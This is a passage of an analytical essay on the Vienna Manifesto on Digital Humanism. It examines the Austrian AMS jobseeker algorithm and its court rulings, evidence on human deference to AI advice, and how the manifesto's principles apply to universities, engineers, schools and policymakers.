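The same authority had already fought a long case about what counts as a human decision. From 2016 the Austrian public employment service, AMS, developed a statistical model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It planned to make the model, called AMAS, mandatory for its advisers from January 2021. The model uses ten pieces of information, including age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career. The developers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, set out how the results sort people into three groups:

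- High chances: a probability above 66% of at least 90 days' employment within seven months.
- Low chances: a probability below 25% of at least 180 days' employment within two years.
- Medium chances: everyone else.

Principle 5 applies because the sorting could affect human rights. *AMS Algorithm on trial* (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager, 2020) points out that the groups receive different resources for further training. People with low chances could still use 90 to 95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised courses, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Using gender, nationality and health also raises the question of discrimination. In the developers' published formula, being a woman lowers the log-odds of finding work by 0.14. A man with a 67% chance would be in the high group, while a woman with otherwise identical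 data would have about a 64% chance and be in the medium group. This might help her, because the medium group gets the most intensive support, but a similar deduction near the lower threshold could put her in the low group and exclude her from the expensive courses.

AMS (2019) told the digital rights group epicenter.works that the predictions were right about 80% or 85% of the time, depending on the target. The service said the real test was whether advisers would predict better on their own. That is a reasonable question about accuracy, but principle 5 doesn't make human decisions conditional on humans predicting better.

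The adviser normally decided on the group after a conversation with the jobseeker. Training slides by AMS (2020) list two exceptions: a general rule could fix the group, for example for young people, and a further check called the *Perspektivencheck* could override the adviser's decision. The rule seems compatible with principle 5 because people wrote it, but the check is compatible only if a person carries it out.

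The order of events may matter more. The slides call the score a "second opinion", but in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's account of the facts it is a "starting point" for the conversation. A second opinion should come after the adviser's own, because an adviser who has seen the word "low" before the jobseeker has spoken will find it harder to form an independent view. AMS could have met principle 5 more convincingly by asking advisers to record their own estimate before showing them the score.

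The courts disagreed about whether this was a human decision:

- In August 2020 the Datenschutzbehörde banned AMAS from the following January unless AMS could show a suitable legal basis. It argued, among other things, that advisers with less time per client might adopt the score as a matter of routine.
- In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because advisers had the final say. This is roughly the "not entirely" standard of the plain-language version.
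- In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. Training and instructions might show that the grouping did not rest solely on the score, it reasoned, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had to find out what else advisers considered and how much it counted.
- In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time after examining the advisers' role.

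The 2025 judgment called that role "substantive". PPC Land reports that advisers were obliged to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and each office could check whether advisers were accepting scores without thinking. AMS trained them to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. On these findings, AMAS formally met principle 5.

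Whether it would have done so in practice is unknown, because mandatory use never began. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive, given the guidelines and controls. Better evidence would be how many scores advisers changed during the pilot and how often those changes were right. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the judgment as supporting the tool's continued use, but according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS had already had to delete the data and the project had ended. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) applied the legal test again in a later case about people's right to information.

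Accountability is the hardest part of principle 5 to apply here. An adviser can answer for placing one person in a group, but not for the thresholds of 66% and 25% or the policy behind them, which advisers did not choose. According to AMS, external providers would take over intensive support for people with low chances, which would free time for the medium group and for finding people jobs. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) treats the system as a way of making austerity politics effective. If so, the "decision makers" who should be accountable include managers and ministers. A study described on the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm* page, with contributors from TU Wien, recommended public consultations as well as rights of access and objection. Consultation gives jobseekers some influence over the policy, which advisers cannot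 offer.

### When people defer to the machine

A human decision may be a formality if people usually do what the software recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 participants, who chose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Simulated AI systems gave them recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

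No real jobs were at stake, and other experiments are less discouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three from the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, and the largest involved 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Perhaps people defer to any advice that seems competent. The finding is only partly reassuring, because one piece of software can repeat the same mistake in every office in the country, whereas human experts make different mistakes.

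The manifesto answers this objection. If the human only confirms the machine's choice, the machine is no longer "only" supporting the decision, and the organisation has broken principle 5. So the evidence on deference shows that the rule is hard to follow, not that it is wrong. Organisations can make it easier by giving staff enough time, hiding the score until they have formed a view, and checking how often they override it. These measures cost money, though, and organisations often buy the software to save money.

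### When the machine is more accurate

The other objection is that the human may be worse at the task. The preamble acknowledges that machines surpass people at many tasks, and the gap has since grown. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

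In 100 of the very hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong and the physicians get 64 wrong. A doctor who uses the AI can improve on it only by spotting some of its 17 errors without rejecting too many of its 83 correct answers. For many doctors, the safest policy would be to accept the AI's diagnosis nearly every time. This makes the two objections worse in combination, because as the AI improves, deferring to it becomes more sensible and the human decision matters less.

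One reply is that somebody must be accountable, and a machine cannot be. This is true, but it doesn't follow that a human has to make each decision. A hospital could accept full liability for its diagnostic software, as it does for its laboratory equipment, and patients might be better off.

The reply based on dignity is stronger, though it applies more to some decisions than to others. Prem links human dignity to people's ability to act and decide for themselves, and holds that technology should strengthen that ability. People who may lose a benefit or their liberty have reason to want a person who can listen to them, give reasons and make an exception. These decisions also involve judgements about fairness, on which a machine can't simply be more accurate. Diagnosis is different because there is usually a correct answer, and few patients would choose a worse diagnosis for the sake of dignity.

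Principle 5 allows an AI to diagnose if "decision" means the choice of what to do, because the patient and doctor still decide on treatment. That seems the most sensible reading, and it fits the demand that machines should support human decisions. But it does not work in every case. The SCHUFA score was also only a finding about someone, yet it determined almost everything that followed.

Prem cites Paola, and Blume and Rauchbauer, for proposals to turn the principle into a new human right to human decision-making, in response to the growing number of decisions made by AI. He lists this right among the limits to digitalisation that digital humanism should study, along with non-digital services for people who cannot or do not want to use digital ones.

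If people could waive a right to a human decision, it would answer much of the objection about accuracy, because a patient could choose the machine while a jobseeker could insist on an adviser. Principle 5 gives neither of them that choice, because it places a duty on whoever makes decisions. But a right that people can waive is weak protection for those who would face hardship if they used it. A jobseeker who can have the computer's answer today or a human's in six weeks may well take the computer's, even if they would have preferred a human's.

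## Whom it addresses and what it asks of universities, practitioners and schools

The preamble addresses academic communities, industrial leaders, politicians, policy makers and professional societies "all around the globe", and encourages them to "actively participate in policy formation". This appeal makes most sense for academics and professional societies, who could otherwise leave policy to others. Politicians already make policy, and technology companies already try to influence it. Vardi wrote in a January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, that the industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for decades.

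The 2026 German edition by Werthner and colleagues adds educators to the list and rewrites the appeal as *Mischt Euch ein und beteiligt Euch!*, roughly "Speak up and take part!" It asks readers to help shape policy through expertise and public engagement, wherever and however they can. The new wording better suits people who hold no office. But neither version addresses users, trade unions or consumer groups, although the preamble calls for "broad societal engagement".

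The manifesto's authors also admit a "joint responsibility for the current situation". Vardi argues in *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* that even professors should accept a share of it, because much of what technology companies build comes from academic research and universities educated the people who build it.

This helps explain why six of the eleven principles concern the authors' own profession. The authors could also act on those demands without waiting for a parliament. A less flattering explanation is that joint research and new curricula bring universities money and posts, and two of the authors worked for a fund that would soon pay for such research. That interest is a reason to check whether the demands would be difficult for the people who wrote them to meet, though it doesn't make the demands wrong. Prem finds an "academic and political undertone" in the manifesto, which he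 connects with its focus on debate, knowledge and universities and its call to shape technology policy. The political tone is strongest in principles 1 to 5 and the academic one in principles 6 to 11.

### Universities and researchers

In Principle 6, the manifesto calls research across disciplines "a prerequisite" for tackling the challenges ahead. It says computer science and other technological disciplines "must collaborate" with the social sciences, humanities and other sciences. It places this duty only on the technological disciplines and doesn't require sociologists, for example, to learn how software works.

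A funder can check whether projects combine disciplines, as the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) did in its first digital humanism call. Its presentation for applicants, *Proposers' Day* (2020), made collaboration between computing and the social sciences or humanities mandatory. The fund received 99 short proposals and admitted 26 to the next round. Strassnig and Lasinger (2020) told those applicants in *Digital Humanism Call 2020* that, besides quality, the main reasons for rejection included a lack of interdisciplinarity and the use of computing merely as a tool. The second reason is a stricter test of collaboration, because a historian who hires a programmer has a mixed team but may not have a shared question. Still, a jury can judge only the plan and the team, and has to guess whether the two sides will learn from each other.

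Principle 7, on universities, is the weakest of the eleven. It states that universities produce knowledge and cultivate critical thought, so they "have a special responsibility and have to be aware of that", but it doesn't specify what they are responsible for. A university could comply just by agreeing with the principle, and nobody could show that it had failed to. The 2026 German edition softens "have to" to *sollen* ("should").

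The manifesto doesn't mention research funding, which would have been an obvious thing to include. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, Vardi points out that Facebook gave millions of dollars for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. Google supports the $1 million prize that comes with the Turing Award, the highest honour of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computing. If principle 7 required universities to publish what companies pay them and on what conditions, anyone could check whether they complied, and some universities would find the requirement uncomfortable.

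Under Principle 8, academic and industrial researchers "must engage openly with wider society" and reflect on their approaches as part of their daily practice, while defending the freedom of thought and science. The manifesto doesn't explain what should happen if the public wants a line of research stopped. Otherwise, university researchers can feasibly meet these demands, and funders can check that they do. The WWTF, for example, required full proposals to include a plan for reaching people outside academia.

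In a company, the employer decides what its researchers may publish. Vardi recounts the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. She left abruptly in December 2020, amid public controversy, after managers asked her to withdraw an unpublished paper on the risks and biases of large language models or remove the names of all its Google authors. Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. Under Principle 8, someone in Gebru's position should speak openly, but the principle includes no demand that Google let her. It would have been better to demand that companies let their researchers publish findings about harm. Professional bodies can apply some pressure. The ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency suspended Google's sponsorship in response to these events, though this was a small penalty for a company of Google's size.

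### What an employed engineer can do

Under Principle 9, practitioners should accept a "shared responsibility" for the effects of information technology, recognise that "no technology is neutral" and learn to notice possible benefits as well as downsides. These are all states of mind, so a programmer could adopt them and still ship the same product. The 2026 German edition is stronger because practitioners must also take the advantages and disadvantages into account *in der Umsetzung*, when they put the technology into practice. An employer or auditor could check this by asking a team which harms it had considered and what it had changed as a result.

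The claim that no technology is neutral follows from the preamble's argument that technologies carry their makers' values. If engineers have a professional duty to recognise this, they can't excuse themselves by saying that they only built the tool and that any harm is the user's fault. Taken literally, the claim is too sweeping, since a routine that sorts a list of numbers favours nobody in a way that matters. But the duty doesn't depend on the claim being true of every technology. Engineers often can't tell in advance which of their choices will matter, so they have reason enough to examine them. The mention of "benefits" and "downsides" adds little, because someone who thinks a knife is neutral would agree that it has both.

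Suppose an engineer improves ad targeting at a social network and comes to believe that the harm comes from collecting the data at all. Acknowledging her responsibility doesn't give her any power over the business model. She can propose collecting less data, but that would cut revenue, and if she resigns, the company can replace her.

Four months before the manifesto, Vardi argued that computing had a crisis of public policy, not of ethics. He thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give up surveillance-based advertising over ethical qualms when it was enormously profitable and, in many countries, legal. He compared the problem to road safety, where the death rate has fallen for over a century because of safer cars and roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers. The argument is convincing for companies but less so for individuals, because a driving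 licence imposes duties on each driver and the law works partly by making drivers answerable.

Vardi signed the manifesto, which calls for both laws and a sense of responsibility. In 2021 he still thought the "ethical lens" was too narrow for technology's impact on society, according to the announcement of his Gödel Lecture at TU Wien, *Technology Is Driving the Future, But Who Is Steering?* (Vitt, 2021). Later, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, he still wants laws but believes that there is an ethics crisis too, because people who work for large technology companies don't seem to ask themselves hard questions. On whether it is ethical to work for such a company, he answers, "It depends." His example is Uber under Travis Kalanick, when the company skirted regulations and dismissed safety problems. Many employees didn't know, but many did and stayed, and no whistleblower came forward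 until 2022, when one leaked more than 124,000 files.

This is more demanding than principle 9 because it makes leaving or speaking out a real possibility. Whether an employee should do either seems to depend mainly on how much she knows and whether she can change anything from inside. Lee doubts that ethical engineers can guarantee good outcomes, but his view and Vardi's later one could both be right, because an engineer may have a duty not to take part in something harmful even if her refusal doesn't stop it.

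James Larus, who also co-wrote the manifesto, had earlier placed more responsibility on governments. *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018), a report that Werthner also co-wrote, made ten recommendations to policy leaders about automated decisions. One was to define clear legal responsibilities for the use and effects of such systems. An article on the report in Communications of the ACM gives the computing professions and the industry the milder obligation "to start a conversation" with the other disciplines and institutions affected. The manifesto does not repeat the recommendation on legal responsibility, though it partly overlaps with principle 3, which calls for laws that ensure "accountability".

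Engineers have more power when they act together, as the word "shared" in principle 9 suggests. In the 1980s, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argued that nobody could write software reliable enough for the missile-defence system the US government was planning. The group dissolved in 2013, and Vardi wants the ACM to take the lead instead. Licensing would go further. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, doctors, lawyers and engineers in older fields need a licence and can lose it for breaking ethical norms. With a licence, the engineer in the example could refuse an order on the grounds that obeying it would end her career, and so could her replacement. But a licensing body can only punish people for breaking a definite rule, and principle 9 doesn't contain one. The ACM has a code of ethics. According to *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*,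 also in Communications of the ACM, such codes can raise awareness, stimulate debate and develop good practices, which is about as much as principle 9 could achieve.

### Courses and schools

Principle 10 calls for a "vision" for "new educational curricula" that combine the humanities, social sciences and engineering. It does not specify who should develop this vision, which would be easier to produce than a course. Larus and colleagues were more specific, recommending that "comparable social education" complement technical education, which a university could check by counting teaching hours. The 2026 German edition adds reflection to the qualities that future computer scientists need and extends the principle to other professions.

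Some universities already teach this way. At Harvard, philosophers join computing courses to teach students about bias in machine learning, fake news and accessibility. The article on licensing in Communications of the ACM calls the results positive and cites students' eagerness for more. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that graduates go on to build different products, and Vardi's doubts in 2019 were partly about universities that hurried to launch such courses. TU Wien's list of milestones, on its page *Digital Humanism*, includes lectures on the subject for doctoral students in 2025, but most future engineers never take a doctorate.

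Principle 11 calls for education in informatics and its effects on society to start "as early as possible". In most countries this is a job for education ministries, which the manifesto doesn't name. The principle gives no starting age, so a ministry can always reply that an earlier start wasn't possible. TU Wien Informatics reports that one Vienna secondary school, the Stubenbastei, has set up an elective in digital humanism. It uses a textbook, *Digitalisierung und Wir*, that Werthner and the computer scientist Peter Knees, also a manifesto author, edited with a Vienna library director. The elective reaches only the pupils who choose it, and teaching could start before secondary school.

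The principle also leaves out everyone who has left school. Vickers and Aumair (2025), in *Volkshochschulen im KI-Zeitalter*, want adult education centres to fill the gap by offering courses in critical media use and involving learners in the design of digital tools. They found that the general public knows neither the manifesto nor the term "digital humanism". They suspect this is because the manifesto's language is difficult and it focuses on business, technology and science at the expense of practical use. They also name human dignity as one of the manifesto's two basic demands, although the word "dignity" doesn't appear in it.

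### Who responded

The manifesto had 1,269 signatures in February 2025, according to Vickers and Aumair, and TU Wien's *Supporters* page showed the same number in September 2026. Either nobody signed in those 19 months or the counter stopped updating. Interest in the wider initiative doesn't seem to have collapsed, since TU Wien reports that the initiative's fellowship for visiting researchers drew a record 497 applications for summer 2027.

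Fifteen institutions have signed the manifesto. Ten are Austrian, including TU Wien, its informatics faculty and its library, each counted separately. Professional societies are well represented, among them Informatics Europe and the Austrian Computer Society. A few businesses have signed, but no large technology company or government has. Colleagues abroad helped spread the manifesto. Prem counts eight translations by the end of 2023, and TU Wien counted nine languages in September 2024.

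Researchers responded most clearly, and funding was available to them. The WWTF's 2020 call offered at least €2 million, according to its *Call 2020 Digital Humanism* (2020). For the 2023 call, WWTF's *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie 2023* lists 60 short proposals and six funded projects, which shared €3.5 million. One project studies what citizens want from the algorithms used in participatory budgeting, and another studies how authoritarian regimes suppress social media. The fund is also contributing €1.8 million to a doctoral college at three Vienna universities from October 2024 to September 2029, according to WWTF's *Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism*. The University of Vienna says the college's students need supervisors from at least two universities and two disciplines, so principle 6 has become a condition of admission there. These programmes show that academics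 will work across disciplines when a grant requires it, but it is harder to tell whether they would do so otherwise.

*Introduction to Digital Humanism*, an open-access textbook, reached far more people than the manifesto's list of signatures suggests, passing one million downloads by March 2026, according to TU Wien's *One Million Downloads for Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2026). A 2024 announcement of one million downloads had counted two books together. Lynda Hardman, one of the manifesto's authors, spoke of "one million readers", but one reader can download a book several times and many people never open what they download. The figure also doesn't show how many were engineers, students or officials, so it is weak evidence for Werthner's view that people "across disciplines" are looking for such frameworks.

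Industry's involvement is harder to document. In 2022 the fund and the Vienna Business Agency paid for "roadmaps" to bring digital humanism into the strategies of local companies and research organisations, according to the fund's page *Digital Humanism*. In October 2025 a symposium invited companies to share their success stories, so it probably drew few companies whose efforts had failed.

Politicians took up the name early. On 30 June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism, which TU Wien describes in *Digital Humanism*. They acknowledged the opportunities of digitalisation, called for respect for human rights and condemned the use of technology for disinformation. The Czech minister, Jakub Kulhánek, came close to the preamble when he said that technology "should serve us and not the other way around". The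 three countries then held a workshop in Brussels in March 2022. The Council of the European Union's *High-level workshop on “Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence”* (2022) records that participants wanted more awareness and up-to-date laws based on human rights. It doesn't mention monopolies or name a law that any of the three governments would change. Ministers could endorse the preamble's values without giving up much, and foreign ministers don't run competition authorities or schools.
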